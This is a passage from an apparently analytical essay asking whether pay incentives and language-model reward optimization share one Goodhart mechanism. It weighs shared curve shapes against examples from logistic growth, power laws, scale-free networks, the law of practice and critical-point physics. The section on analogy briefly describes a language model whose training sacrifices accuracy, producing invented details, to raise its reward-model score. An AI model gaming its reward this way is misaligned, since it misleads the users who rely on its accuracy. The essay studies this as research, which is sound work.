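Darwin thought useful traits almost worthless as evidence of ancestry. Whales and fish have similar bodies because both swim, and swimming would have favoured that body in separate lines too. The National Humanities Center's *Common Ancestry and Natural Selection in Darwin’s Origin* (2010) explains that to weigh a shared trait, one therefore has to judge whether selection favoured it in each line. By contrast, a giraffe and an elephant have the same number of bones in their necks, although their necks are very different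 lengths. It is hard to see why two unrelated designs would settle on the same number, so this arbitrary detail is much better evidence. (Darwin's rule has exceptions. Sober and Steel show that a useful trait can be stronger evidence than a neutral one if selection has kept it from changing.)

The unified Goodhart law is about a common mechanism, not a common ancestor, which changes which matches are useful as evidence. The similar shape of whales and fish is poor evidence that they are closely related, but good evidence that the same physical problem shaped both. For both kinds of claim, a match is stronger evidence if it would rarely occur were the claim false.

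Many mechanisms can produce an inverted U, so finding one in two fields is weak evidence that they share a mechanism. A match in an unusual detail would be stronger evidence. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, the goal rises by one unit for each unit of the proxy until the free resources run out, then falls by half a unit for each further unit, so the curve has a sharp corner at its peak. Most of the other mechanisms would produce a rounded top. A sharp corner in both fields, at the point where some measured resource ran out, would therefore be much better evidence than two rounded humps.

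A match can even count against a common origin. Sober and Steel imagine a trait with three forms, where an ancestor has the first or third form with a probability of 0.49 each and the second with a probability of 0.02. One lineage readily evolves the second form from the first but not from the third, and the other readily evolves it from the third but not from the first. If both species now have the second form, a single ancestor would almost certainly have needed that form already, and the probability of that is only 0.02. Separate ancestors could have had different forms, and each had a probability of 0.51 (0.49 + 0.02) of having a suitable one, so the probability of the match is about 0.51², or 0.26. The match is therefore about 13 times more probable with separate ancestors.

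Similarly, the neglected-feature mechanism gives no reason to expect a fall in the Indian games, which had no unpaid task. Ariely and colleagues did find a fall, which counts against this mechanism as an explanation of both curves, however alike they look.

### Rivals that nobody has thought of

Underdetermination means that the available evidence fits several incompatible explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits both one orange with eight apples and two oranges with six apples.

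Similarly, two rise-then-fall curves rule out mechanisms that could only make the goal rise, but leave many others possible. The teacher's bonus and the trembling hands from the earlier examples even lead to equations of the same form. A more precise curve of the goal against pressure would not distinguish between the two, but a record of how much time people spend on unpaid tasks might.

Underdetermination can therefore be temporary. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argue that two theories with the same observable consequences today may have different ones later, because scientists develop new instruments and change their background assumptions. They add that other evidence may already support one theory better. The recordings from monkeys' brains provide such support for the idea that very high rewards can spoil the preparation of a movement.

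Kyle Stanford, the philosopher who wrote the encyclopedia entry, thinks that temporary underdetermination is a serious problem if it keeps coming back. The evidence for Aristotle's mechanics, and later for Descartes's and Newton's, also fitted theories that nobody had yet conceived. He concludes that today's theories probably have well-supported rivals that nobody has thought of either. Philip Kitcher responds to worries about unknown rivals by asking that someone first produce one, so that scientists can consider whether it is serious. That is a reasonable demand when a theory has no known competitor, but the inverted U already has several competing explanations.

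The Bayes factor is also less certain because nobody can list every mechanism that could be at work. The "separate mechanisms" hypothesis covers every possible pair of them, and the 0.42 is an average over those pairs. If researchers discover another mechanism that easily produces a rise and a fall, the average goes up and the matching shapes become weaker evidence for a common mechanism.

The unknown rivals also include other common mechanisms. The two fields might share one that has nothing to do with proxies, and matching curves would support it too. The 35 percent is the probability that the two curves have *some* common mechanism, so the probability of the unified Goodhart law can only be part of it.

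### When a good fit persuades

Psychologists have argued about the related question of how much to trust a theory because its curve fits the data. In *How persuasive is a good fit*, Roberts and Pashler (2000) argue that a good fit alone provides very little support for a theory. Readers also need to know which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule out those results, and how probable other results were.

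Suppose the unified law guarantees that the two fields have the same kind of curve but makes four kinds equally likely: the goal keeps rising, levels off, rises and then falls, or falls from the start. The probability of two rise-then-fall curves is then 0.25, compared with 0.42 under separate mechanisms. The Bayes factor is about 0.6, so the match *lowers* the probability of the law from 20 to 13 percent. This objection can be raised against the account of John and colleagues, but it does not refute their account, because they did not base it on curves.

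The Indian results show why the precision of the data matters. The middle group did only slightly better than the lowest-paid group. This difference fits a theory that predicts a rise, but it is too uncertain to rule out a theory that predicts a slight fall.

The number of pay levels affects how surprising a peak is. If pay had no effect and there were no ties, the middle of three groups would have the highest result one time in three. With five levels, only 14 of the 120 possible orders rise to a single peak inside the range and then fall, so chance would produce one about 12 percent of the time. With ten levels, only 510 of about 3.6 million orders do. An experiment with ten levels could therefore provide very strong evidence against chance. It would provide much weaker evidence against a separate mechanism, since most such mechanisms produce smooth curves.

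Rodgers and Rowe replied to Roberts and Pashler with six theories that they thought had first gained acceptance through good fits alone. In *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler accept Kepler's work as good science but not as a counterexample, because it was clear which observations would have contradicted Kepler, so the fit counted as evidence. They consider the three examples from psychology flawed. Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, develops the same requirement, that a theory should have passed a test it might plausibly have failed.

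This standard can be too demanding if it requires every theory of human behaviour to make exact numerical predictions. The blog post *ok i reread that classic paper by paul meehl and* (2026) agrees with the psychologist Paul Meehl that testing a precise model differs fundamentally from testing a vague prediction of direction. But it advises against telling psychologists and economists to imitate physics, because precise models in their fields are gross simplifications that nobody expects to fit exactly. A defender of the unified law can reasonably decline to predict a peak to two decimal places, but the law must still exclude some plausible result.

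### The case for analogy

A shared shape has sometimes led to a correct conclusion. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing drugs against muscle spasms when one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, which researchers had only seen with morphine. He guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain, and it did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses the case as an example. The shape was rare, and meperidine's chemical structure resembled morphine's, which gave Schaumann an independent reason to expect similar effects.

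Other similarities have misled people. For many years, some nineteenth-century physicists compared atoms to tuning forks and searched the light that atoms emit for patterns like musical overtones. Quantum theory later explained that light differently.

The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 that a good analogy in science has to meet three conditions:

- The two systems share observable features.
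- In the system that people understand better, the shared features are causally connected to the feature they want to infer, and nothing rules out the same kind of connection in the other system.
- The two systems are not known to differ in any property or causal relation essential to the comparison.

The causal condition explains why counting resemblances is not enough. The relation "has the same colour as" between swans follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as" between line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody would conclude from the shared rules that line segments of the same length do too.

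Hesse's conditions are probably too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. His reasoning was sensible, even though he knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and the attraction. Mathematicians also use analogies that involve no causes.

Paul Bartha's version, from 2010, allows for such cases. He asks for a clear connection, causal or otherwise, between the known similarities and the conclusion in the familiar system. He also asks for reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new system, and that no critical difference prevents it. John Norton doubts that any general rule for analogies will work and thinks that particular facts about the two systems must justify each analogy. For Goodhart's law, his advice would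 lead to much the same inquiry into how bonuses and training runs work.

This is the strongest case for the unified law. In the school, teachers take time away from the library because the reward leaves it out. The same causal connection could hold for a language model if its reward model also leaves something out and training sacrifices it for a higher score. Accuracy is a plausible candidate, given the invented details that Wang and colleagues found.

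The analogy between language models and teachers is therefore more promising than the one between language models and the players in India, even though Sohl-Dickstein plots no curve for teachers. The players' score left nothing important out, and the matching humps in the curves for players and language models do not make up for that difference.

People also often use analogies to show that an idea deserves investigation, without claiming that it is probably true. Sohl-Dickstein's comparison does this well, and a probability of 35 percent would be more than enough to justify an experiment.

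### What a defender would have to show

A defender of the unified law would first have to say which mechanism the two fields share and what result it rules out. "Strong pressure on an imperfect measure eventually does harm" rules out very little, because a defender can always say that a harmless measure hasn't been pushed hard enough. "The goal falls because effort moves from a neglected feature to a rewarded one" is much better, because it would be wrong if the goal fell while the neglected feature stayed the same.

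The defender would then have to find the parts of this arrangement in both fields. For pay, this requires an experiment that records both the rewarded measure and the unrewarded goal at several levels of reward. None of the experiments with three or more levels has recorded both. For language models, the defender would have to identify the feature that the reward model leaves out and show that training reduces it. The defender should also choose cases by a rule fixed in advance, so that flat and falling curves are included.

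Finally, the defender would need a match that separate mechanisms would seldom produce, such as a correctly predicted peak. A shared arrangement does not by itself determine where the peak lies, so the defender would have to measure the necessary constants in the second field without using the curve. Suppose rival mechanisms are equally likely to place the peak anywhere in a certain range, while the unified law places it in a specific tenth of that range. A peak there would be about ten times as probable under the law as under the rivals.

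This would raise the probability of a common mechanism from 35 percent to about 84 percent, or from 20 to about 71 percent for someone who gave the original match no weight because of how the cases were chosen. The factor of ten applies only if the defender predicts the peak's location before anyone measures it. If the constants can be adjusted afterwards, almost any peak will fit, and the factor falls to about 1.

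## Learning from earlier curves claimed to be universal

Scientists have claimed several times that one curve describes many unrelated systems. They proposed such curves for populations, networks and people learning a skill, and other researchers later checked each one. The resulting disputes show how these claims go wrong and which errors researchers can catch by examining the curve more closely.

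### Logistic growth

A small population with plenty of food grows in proportion to its size. As it gets larger, food and space run short and growth slows down. The simplest equation for this is

growth per year = rN(1 − N/K)

where N is the population, r is its growth rate while it is small, and K is the largest population that its surroundings can support. If r is 3 percent and K is 100, a population of 10 grows by 2.7 percent a year and a population of 90 by 0.3 percent. Over time N follows an S-shaped curve, the logistic curve.

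Pierre-François Verhulst introduced the logistic curve in 1838, but hardly anyone used it until Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed rediscovered it in 1920. Although they knew that fitting a curve could not by itself reveal the law behind it, Pearl came to present the logistic as a law of population growth. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Pearl Verhulst logistic process*, populations often follow the curve closely even when they violate its assumptions, so people wrongly treated it as a universal law. *The early origins of the logit model* (2004) recounts that others found the same function independently, some of them while studying chemical reactions in which a product speeds up its own formation.

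The mathematician William Feller disputed the logistic law of growth in 1940, showing in *On the logistic law of growth and its empirical verifications in biology* that other S-shaped curves fitted the same data. Savageau points out that the running total of any probability distribution behaves like limited growth, so an enormous number of distributions could serve as growth curves. The Gompertz curve, a popular alternative, rises fastest at about 37 percent of its final height, while the logistic does so at 50 percent. In *The Gompertz curve as a growth curve*, Winsor saw no particular reason to expect the Gompertz curve to fit more kinds of data than any other S-shaped curve with three constants.

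The population of the United States from 1790 to 1920, a standard example of logistic growth, shows why the choice of curve matters. The three curves in the table all pass exactly through the census counts for 1790, 1850 and 1910, which were 3.9, 23.2 and 92.0 million. The other figures, also in millions, are each curve's estimates for other years and its ceiling.

| | 1820 | 1880 | 1970 | Ceiling |
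|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 9.6 | 50.2 | 203 | |
| Logistic | 9.8 | 50.2 | 168 | 197 |
| Running total of a normal distribution | 10.0 | 48.5 | 251 | about 940 |
| Gompertz | 10.1 | 48.2 | 268 | about 10,900 |

The logistic fits best in 1820 and 1880, though the other two curves are within 5 percent in both years. But the highest ceiling is 55 times the lowest, and by 1970 all three curves are badly wrong, with the logistic 17 percent too low. Between 1790 and 1910 the country more than tripled its territory and took in millions of immigrants, and the equation allows for neither. So the logistic's good fit did not mean that the mechanism in the equation was at work, or that the population was approaching the curve's ceiling.

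### Straight lines on logarithmic axes

Most of the later disputes are about power laws. A quantity follows a power law if the frequency of a value x is proportional to x^−α, where α is a constant called the exponent. If α is 2, values ten times as large are always a hundred times as rare, whether you go from 1 to 10 or from 1,000 to 10,000. People's heights don't follow a power law, because almost everyone is close to the average. City populations come closer, because some cities are far larger than the average. The average American city or town had 8,226 people in 2000, a tiny fraction of New York's population.

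Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(frequency) = constant − α log(x)

so a power law appears as a straight line with slope −α when both axes are logarithmic. For about a century, researchers looked for power laws by plotting their data this way and checking whether the points fell roughly on a line.

But many other curves look nearly straight on logarithmic axes. In a log-normal distribution, for example, the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal distribution. The slope of its density on logarithmic axes is −1 − (ln x − μ)/σ², where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm. With μ = 0.3 and σ = 2, the slope is −1.6 at x = 15, −2.2 at x = 150 and −2.8 at x = 1,500. The line bends slowly, and the largest values are usually so few and scattered that the bend is easy to miss.

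Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, drew 100 values each from a log-normal distribution, an exponential distribution and a true power law. All three samples looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes. Fitting a line by eye or by least squares is also a poor way to find the exponent. When they generated 10,000 values from a power law with an exponent of 2.5, lines fitted to the logarithm of a histogram gave exponents between 1.2 and 1.5.

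### A stricter test

Clauset and colleagues proposed a procedure with three steps.

1. Estimate where the power law begins and how steep it is. Few quantities follow a power law over their whole range, so the researcher looks for a minimum value above which the data come closest to one. The exponent is then α = 1 + n/S, where n is the number of values above the minimum and S is the sum of ln(value/minimum). For the values 10, 12, 16, 25 and 80, with a minimum of 10, S is 3.65 and α is about 2.4.
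2. Check whether the power law is plausible. The researcher measures the largest gap between the data and the fitted curve, then generates a few thousand artificial data sets from the fitted power law and measures the same gap in each, after fitting each one afresh. If no more than a tenth of them have a larger gap than the real data, the power law is ruled out.
3. Compare the power law with rivals such as the log-normal. The likelihood-ratio test asks under which distribution the observed data would be more probable, and whether the difference is too large to be chance.

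The third step is needed because passing the second means only that the data do not rule out a power law, and small samples rarely rule one out. For example, the data on electrical blackouts passed easily, but they covered only 211 blackouts, and the power law was fitted to just 59 of them.

Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 data sets that others had suspected of following power laws. Seven failed the second step, among them earthquake intensities, the sizes of forest fires, the wealth of the richest Americans and the number of links to web sites. Of the 17 that passed, they found only one truly convincing, the frequencies of words in *Moby-Dick*. They could rule out the log-normal for just one data set, the sizes of files sent over the web, which had also failed the power-law test. For cities, wars, terrorist attacks and several others, they could not tell from the data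 whether a power law or one of its rivals fit better.

### Are networks scale-free?

The best-known dispute is about networks. A network consists of nodes, such as people or web pages, and the links between them. A node's degree is the number of links it has. In 1999 the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert reported that the degrees in three real networks followed a power law, "independent of the system and the identity of its constituents". Networks with this property are called scale-free, because a power law looks the same at every scale.

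Barabási and Albert also proposed a cause. Networks grow, and new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links, a tendency they called preferential attachment. A page with six links is then three times as likely to attract the next link as a page with two.

To see why this leads to a power law, suppose each new node brings m links. After t nodes have joined, the network has mt links with 2mt ends. A node with k links holds k of those ends, so it gains on average m × k/(2mt), or k/(2t), new links from the next arrival. Its number of links therefore grows with the square root of time, and a node that joined at step s has about m√(t/s) links. That is more than k if s is smaller than tm²/k². Nodes join at a steady pace, so the share of nodes with more than k links is m²/k². The share with exactly k links falls roughly as 1/k³.

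Within a few years, researchers had reported power laws in many other networks and proposed many more mechanisms. *Rare and everywhere* (Holme, 2019) attributes much of the appeal of these power laws to universality, the idea that very different systems can show the same large-scale pattern because they follow the same basic rules. The unified Goodhart law rests on similar reasoning.

Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested the claim on 928 network data sets from biology, technology, transport, information systems and social life. Some data sets yield several simple networks, such as one for incoming links and one for outgoing links. Most of the classes below require at least half of a data set's simple networks to qualify. The classes overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.

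| Class | Requirement | Share of data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Not Scale Free | Meets neither of the next two requirements | 49% |
| Super-Weak | No rival distribution fits better than the power law | 46% |
| Weakest | The power law is plausible | 29% |
| Weak | As Weakest, and the power law covers at least 50 nodes | 19% |
| Strong | As Weak and Super-Weak, with an exponent between 2 and 3 | 10% |
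| Strongest | As Strong, for nearly all the networks in the data set | 4% |

No social network reached the Strong class, but 28 percent of technological networks did. Broido and Clauset conclude that no single universal mechanism explains the variety of real networks.

They also report that a log-normal fitted as well as or better than a power law in 88 percent of cases. That figure combines the 48 percent of cases in which the test favoured the log-normal with the 40 percent in which it could not distinguish the two. The test favoured the power law in the remaining 12 percent.

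The choice of data also matters. Networks of growing fungi and slime moulds make up 28 percent of the collection, and all of them are in the Not Scale Free class. They spread over a surface, so they are unlikely to have nodes with thousands of links. Without them, the Not Scale Free share drops from 49 to about 29 percent, the Super-Weak share rises from 46 to 65 percent, and the Strongest share rises only from 4 to 5 percent. Strong evidence is therefore rare with or without these networks, but the finding that half of all networks show no sign of a power law depends on which networks are in the collection.

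### The defence of a looser definition

Defenders of scale-free networks replied that the test was too strict. Their most common argument, according to Holme, is that the term is well defined only for networks of infinite size. On this view, a network is scale-free if its degree distribution would approach a power law as the network kept growing by the same mechanism. A small network could therefore fail the test now and pass it after growing, or pass now and fail later.

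Many theorists use the term this way, and some famous results depend on that meaning. One is that an epidemic can always reach a large part of a network whose exponent is below 3, however weakly the disease spreads. Strictly, this holds only for infinite networks. Holme suggests keeping both meanings, one for real networks and one for what they would become if they kept growing. But he notes that using the second requires working out how the network grows and extrapolating to infinity, which is impossible if nobody recorded the growth.

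Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018) object in *Scale-free Networks Well Done* that a pure power law is an unrealistic standard. Even preferential attachment does not produce one. When each new node brings one link, the exact share of nodes with degree k is 4/(k(k + 1)(k + 2)). That share is 24 percent below the pure power law 4/k³ at k = 10 and 3 percent below it at k = 100.

They therefore allow the power law to be multiplied by any slowly varying function, one that hardly changes when k doubles if k is already large. The logarithm is an example. Doubling k raises ln k by 30 percent at k = 10, by 10 percent at k = 1,000 and by 5 percent at k = 1,000,000. Statisticians have long used this definition and have methods that reliably estimate the exponent under it, given enough data.

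Voitalov and colleagues applied three such methods to 115 networks with more than 1,000 nodes each. They counted a network as power-law if all three methods gave an exponent below 5, a limit they describe as completely arbitrary. Of the networks with undirected links, 49 percent qualified. Of those with directed links, 24 percent qualified for both incoming and outgoing links, and 82 percent for at least one. They conclude that scale-free networks are definitely not rare.

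Voitalov and colleagues acknowledge that the looser definition applies only as k goes to infinity, so the distribution can have any shape below some very large k. No statistical test can therefore show whether a finite network comes from such a distribution. Their classification does exclude some networks, since it mostly agrees with earlier work in which road networks, for example, did not follow a power law. But the hypothesis itself no longer rules out any finite data set, whereas Roberts and Pashler's first requirement was that a theory rule something out.

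Two other replies from 2019 also concern size. *Extended Scale-Free Networks* cites an earlier result that part of a scale-free network is not strictly scale-free itself. Many data sets cover only part of a network, so the paper suggests a distribution with a correction term instead. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* uses a method from physics to compare samples of different sizes drawn from the same network. In many cases, the samples differed as they would if the network's limited size were hiding a true power law.

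Both sides could be right about the networks, because they mean different things by "scale-free". The strict definition is more useful for inferring a common mechanism, because fewer mechanisms produce networks that meet it. Holme says that before 2018 he and, he believes, most of his colleagues had stopped worrying about exact power laws and cared more about whether a few nodes had far more links than the rest. That is often all one needs to know about a network, but having a few such nodes is not evidence that the network grew in any particular way.

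### Several causes of one power law

Even when data pass every test for a power law, the fit doesn't identify the cause. In a 2004 history of the subject, the computer scientist Michael Mitzenmacher reviewed several unrelated ways to produce a power law, two of which are simple enough to work through here.

The first is random typing, which the psychologist George Miller described in 1957. Suppose a monkey hits 26 letter keys and a space bar with equal probability, and every string between two spaces counts as a word. Each extra letter makes a particular word 27 times as rare but multiplies the number of possible words by 26.

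| Word length | Number of possible words | Ranks, from the most common word | Frequency relative to a one-letter word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 1 to 26 | 1 |
| 2 | 676 | 27 to 702 | 1/27 |
| 3 | 17,576 | 703 to 18,278 | 1/729 |

So whenever the rank goes up about 26 times, the frequency goes down 27 times. Apart from the steps between word lengths, frequency is proportional to the rank raised to the power −1.01, because ln 27/ln 26 is 1.01. (With unequal letter probabilities, the steps become smoother.)

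The calculation can be compared with the one convincing case among the 24 data sets, the number of times each word occurs in *Moby-Dick*. Clauset and colleagues estimated an exponent of 1.95, with a standard error of 0.02. Random typing implies a close value, 1 + 1/1.01, or 1.99, even though Herman Melville chose his words deliberately. The power law in his novel is as well established as any in the collection, but it can't be used to tell whether the words mean anything.

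The other mechanism is growth by random percentages. Suppose that in each period a town either doubles in size, with probability 1/3, or halves, with probability 2/3, except that a town of size 1 cannot shrink any further. In the long run, as many towns must move up from size 1 to size 2 as move down from 2 to 1. A third of the towns of size 1 move up and two thirds of the towns of size 2 move down, so there must be half as many towns of size 2. The same holds at every further step:

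| Size | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of towns | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 |
| Share at least this large | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

The share of towns with a size of at least x is 1/x, which is a power law. Every town has the same chances, unlike in preferential attachment, where towns attract people because they are already large. The lower limit on size produces the power law, and without it the sizes would approach a log-normal distribution. A small change in the assumptions therefore determines which of the two distributions appears, and Clauset and colleagues found these very hard to tell apart.

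*Emergent scale-free networks* (Lynn, Holmes and Palmer, 2024) shows another way that a network can become scale-free, this time without growing. In its model, links detach from random nodes and reconnect, partly by preferential attachment. The model could therefore apply to real networks that do not grow, which Barabási and Albert's explanation cannot cover.

Broido and Clauset conclude that the distribution of degrees is weak evidence about how a network formed, even when its shape is clear. They accept that some networks, such as citations between scientific papers, show strong evidence of something like preferential attachment. But they recommend that such claims rest on more than a single snapshot of the degrees. With a record of how a network grew, for example, researchers can check directly whether nodes gained new links in proportion to the links they already had.

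### The power law of practice

People get faster at a task with practice, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Psychologists long described this with a power function, in which the average response time after N trials is

A + B × N^−r

Here A is the time a person would reach after endless practice, B is the room for improvement and r is the rate of learning. The main rival is an exponential function, A + B × e^−rN. The two look alike on a graph but imply different kinds of learning. Each trial removes the same fraction of the remaining room for improvement under the exponential function, while under the power function that fraction shrinks with practice, as if people became less able to learn.

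In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom compared the two functions on 15 experiments, from motor skills to problem solving. The power function fitted better in all 15 and became known as the power law of practice. Several general theories of the mind had to reproduce it.

But Newell and Rosenbloom had averaged each experiment's data over its participants. Suppose two people each start 10 seconds slower than their best possible time. One cuts the remaining gap by half in every session, and the other by a tenth.

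| Session | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner's excess (seconds) | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Slow learner's excess (seconds) | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| Average excess (seconds) | 10 | 7 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Fraction of the average removed in the next session | 30% | 24% | 19% | 12% | 10% |

Each person's curve is exponential, so its fraction stays constant. The average's fraction falls from 30 to 10 percent, as it would for a power function, because both people contribute to the early improvement but only the slow learner contributes to the later improvement. With many learners, the average can match a power function exactly. If their learning rates r follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the average of e^−rN is 1/(N + 1), a power function of N + 1.

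Psychologists knew about this problem by the late 1990s, and Anderson (1999) lists two papers that had demonstrated it. In 2000 Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort reanalysed data from individual people. Across 17 data sets, the exponential function fitted better than the power function for most participants and conditions. They proposed replacing the power law of practice with an exponential law.

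Their result was open to two objections. The exponential function might have fit better only because it is more flexible, and learning sometimes starts slowly, which puts the power function at a disadvantage because it drops steeply at the beginning. Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018) tested both objections on the same 17 data sets in *Refining the Law of Practice*. They scored each function by how well it should predict data not used to fit it, which removes the advantage of flexibility. They also added versions of both functions with an initial delay.

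An exponential function fit better than a power function in 15 of the 17 data sets. The two exceptions both came from mental arithmetic, and in one of them the two functions fit almost equally well. The power function also gave some strange estimates. For one person learning to press a sequence of keys, it implied a typical time of 15.9 seconds on the first trial and 0.11 seconds after unlimited practice. The exponential function gave more believable estimates of 6.3 and 1.71 seconds.

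These results contradict the power law of practice, but they also give only limited support to the plain exponential function proposed in 2000 to replace it. That function was the best choice in only four of the 17 data sets. The exponential function with a delay was best in eleven, and the power function with a delay in two. In a further data set, 71 percent of the learning curves had sudden jumps, probably because people had found a better method, and even the delayed exponential did not describe these curves adequately. Evans and colleagues treat such exceptions as useful signs that something else is going on, which is a sensible way to use a general curve but a more modest role for it than that of a law.

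### Which errors a better curve can catch

Many networks did not have the claimed shape. The Indian pay experiment, which showed no rise, and the textbook version of the Yerkes-Dodson law have the same weakness. More data and a test that the shape could fail are enough to expose this kind of error.

Growth data did follow an S-shape, but other curves fitted the data about as well as the logistic. The same was true of the formulas that Rafailov and colleagues fitted to their results. Fitting rival curves to the same data can show that several fit, but may not be enough to choose between them. Clauset and colleagues needed very large samples to distinguish a power law from a log-normal, and reward-model experiments have far fewer points on each curve.

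Averaging produced the power law of practice, and it could also produce a rise and fall in pay experiments like the one in India. Gao and colleagues' curves are easier to check for this effect because the same prompts appear at every level of optimization. The sponge riddle shows that the curve for a single prompt can differ from the average.

The remaining error, attributing a curve to the wrong mechanism, cannot be detected from the curve itself. Word frequencies in *Moby-Dick* passed every test of a power law, but random typing would have produced nearly the same exponent. Similarly, even a firmly established rise and fall in performance would not be enough to tell whether neglected tasks or trembling hands had caused it. Physicists faced the same problem with the power laws near critical points, and solved it by explaining why the details of each system stop mattering there.

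## Comparing with a case that succeeded: critical points in physics

Physicists who studied boiling fluids and heated magnets also started from curves that looked alike. In 1895 Pierre Curie measured how the magnetization of nickel changes with temperature, and his curves strongly reminded him of those for the density of carbon dioxide. In 1907 Pierre Weiss modelled a theory of magnets on Johannes van der Waals's theory of fluids. As Levelt Sengers, Hocken and Sengers recount in *Critical-point universality and fluids* (1977), the resemblance was real, but both theories made incorrect numerical predictions. Physicists did not have a good explanation for the resemblance until the 1970s.

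### Boiling water and a hot magnet

Suppose a strong, sealed container holds liquid water with vapour above it. As the container heats up, the liquid becomes less dense and the vapour becomes denser. If the container holds the right amount of water, the two densities become equal at 647 K (374 °C), and above that temperature there is only one uniform fluid. Water's critical point is the temperature and pressure at which the difference disappears. Carbon dioxide has its critical point at 31 °C and a much lower pressure.

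Each atom in a piece of nickel acts as a tiny magnet. When the metal is cool, neighbouring atoms tend to line up, which makes the whole piece magnetic. Heat disturbs this alignment, so the magnetization shrinks as the temperature rises and reaches zero at a critical temperature.

### Guggenheim's plot

In 1945 E. A. Guggenheim compared the liquid and vapour densities of eight fluids. In ordinary units their curves lie far apart because the fluids have different critical points. Argon's critical temperature, for example, is 151 K, while xenon's is 290 K. When Guggenheim divided every temperature by the fluid's critical temperature and every density by its critical density, the eight curves fell onto one, a result called a scaling collapse.

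The lecture note *Law of corresponding states* gives the formulas he fitted. If T is the temperature as a fraction of the critical temperature, and densities are multiples of the critical density, then

- the average of the two densities is 1 + ¾(1 − T)
- the difference between them is 3.5 × (1 − T)^(1/3)

Argon at 136 K and xenon at 261 K are both at T = 0.9. For both, the formulas give an average of 1.075 and a difference of 1.62, so the liquid should be 1.89 times as dense as the fluid at its critical point, and the vapour 0.26 times as dense.

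Guggenheim could not stretch or shift each curve to make it fit, because a fluid's critical temperature and density are measurable properties. He also didn't need to choose a formula first, since the fluids' points lie together whatever curve is fitted to them.

But we can't tell from a collapse which equation the systems share. Van der Waals's equation has two constants for each fluid, and both disappear when we rescale the axes. So fluids that obeyed it exactly would also collapse, but onto a different curve. At T = 0.99, the density difference is about 0.40 on that curve and 0.75 in Guggenheim's formula.

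### The exponent

Close to the critical point, the density difference is proportional to (1 − T)^β. The critical exponent β is 1/2 in van der Waals's theory and 1/3 in Guggenheim's fit. If a fluid comes 1,000 times closer to its critical temperature, the difference shrinks 32-fold with an exponent of 1/2 but only tenfold with 1/3. The exponent has no units and rescaling the axes doesn't change it, so physicists can compare a fluid's exponent directly with a magnet's.

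The simplest model with short-range forces is the Ising model, a grid of arrows that each point up or down and tend to match their neighbours. It represents a uniaxial magnet, whose atoms can line up in either direction along a single axis. It also represents a fluid if an up arrow stands for a molecule and a down arrow for an empty space. The review *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* gives a simulated β of 0.3262 ± 0.0013 for the three-dimensional model.

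For years the fluids seemed to disagree with this model. Levelt Sengers and two colleagues plotted data for several fluids in 1967, and an updated version of the plot puts helium-3, helium-4, xenon, carbon dioxide and water on a single curve. This required setting β to 0.35 and choosing a second exponent and two constants for each fluid. The data collapsed well, but with an exponent that disagreed with the theory.

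The reason was that most of the data came from too far from the critical point. The simple power law holds only very near that point, and further out it has to be multiplied by a correction of roughly 1 + b√(1 − T), where b differs between fluids. If b is 0.5 and the true exponent is 0.326, measuring the slope 1 percent below the critical temperature gives an exponent of 0.350, while measuring it 0.01 percent below gives 0.328.

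Experimenters tested whether this correction was just an excuse by measuring closer to the critical point. This was difficult because a fluid near its critical point compresses under its own weight and so is denser at the bottom of the container than at the top. Robert Hocken and Michael Moldover shone light through a thin cell, kept its temperature steady to 20 millionths of a degree and worked out the density at each height from how the light bent. They found exponents between 0.321 and 0.328 for xenon, carbon dioxide and sulphur hexafluoride, and an impure sample gave similar results.

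Suppose an unrelated cause could have produced any exponent between 0 and 0.5 with equal probability. The chance of falling within 0.004 of a predicted 0.325 would be 0.008/0.5, or 1.6 percent, so even one such match would have a Bayes factor of about 60. But in 1977 theorists had two estimates for the Ising model, 0.3125 and 0.325, and Levelt Sengers and colleagues admitted that they preferred the second only because the fluids fitted it better. Allowing either value halves the Bayes factor to about 30. Later calculations use no data from fluids, so they avoid this weakness. Bonanno, Cappelli and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking the Ising Universality Class in 3 ≤ d &lt; 4 dimensions*, calculated related exponents to about one part in a thousand and found very good agreement between several methods.

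The match in magnets is less precise. *Ising Universality in Three Dimensions* lists a β of 0.315 ± 0.015 for the magnetic compound U₃P₄. It lists 0.289 ± 0.006 for one liquid mixture, which is well below the theoretical value. For another mixture it lists three results between 0.317 and 0.337, each with a stated error of about 0.002 or less, so at least some of these errors must be too small. *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems* also compares fluids, mixtures and uniaxial magnets, and finds substantial agreement, with small discrepancies.

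*Long-range correlations in the statistical theory of critical fluid* (2019) argues that there is good reason to doubt that fluids belong with the Ising model, citing exponents of 0.34 to 0.36 for a number of fluids and 0.385 for heptane. Measurements taken too far from the critical point would give values like these, but someone would have to check each experiment to know whether that explains them.

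### How averaging removes the details

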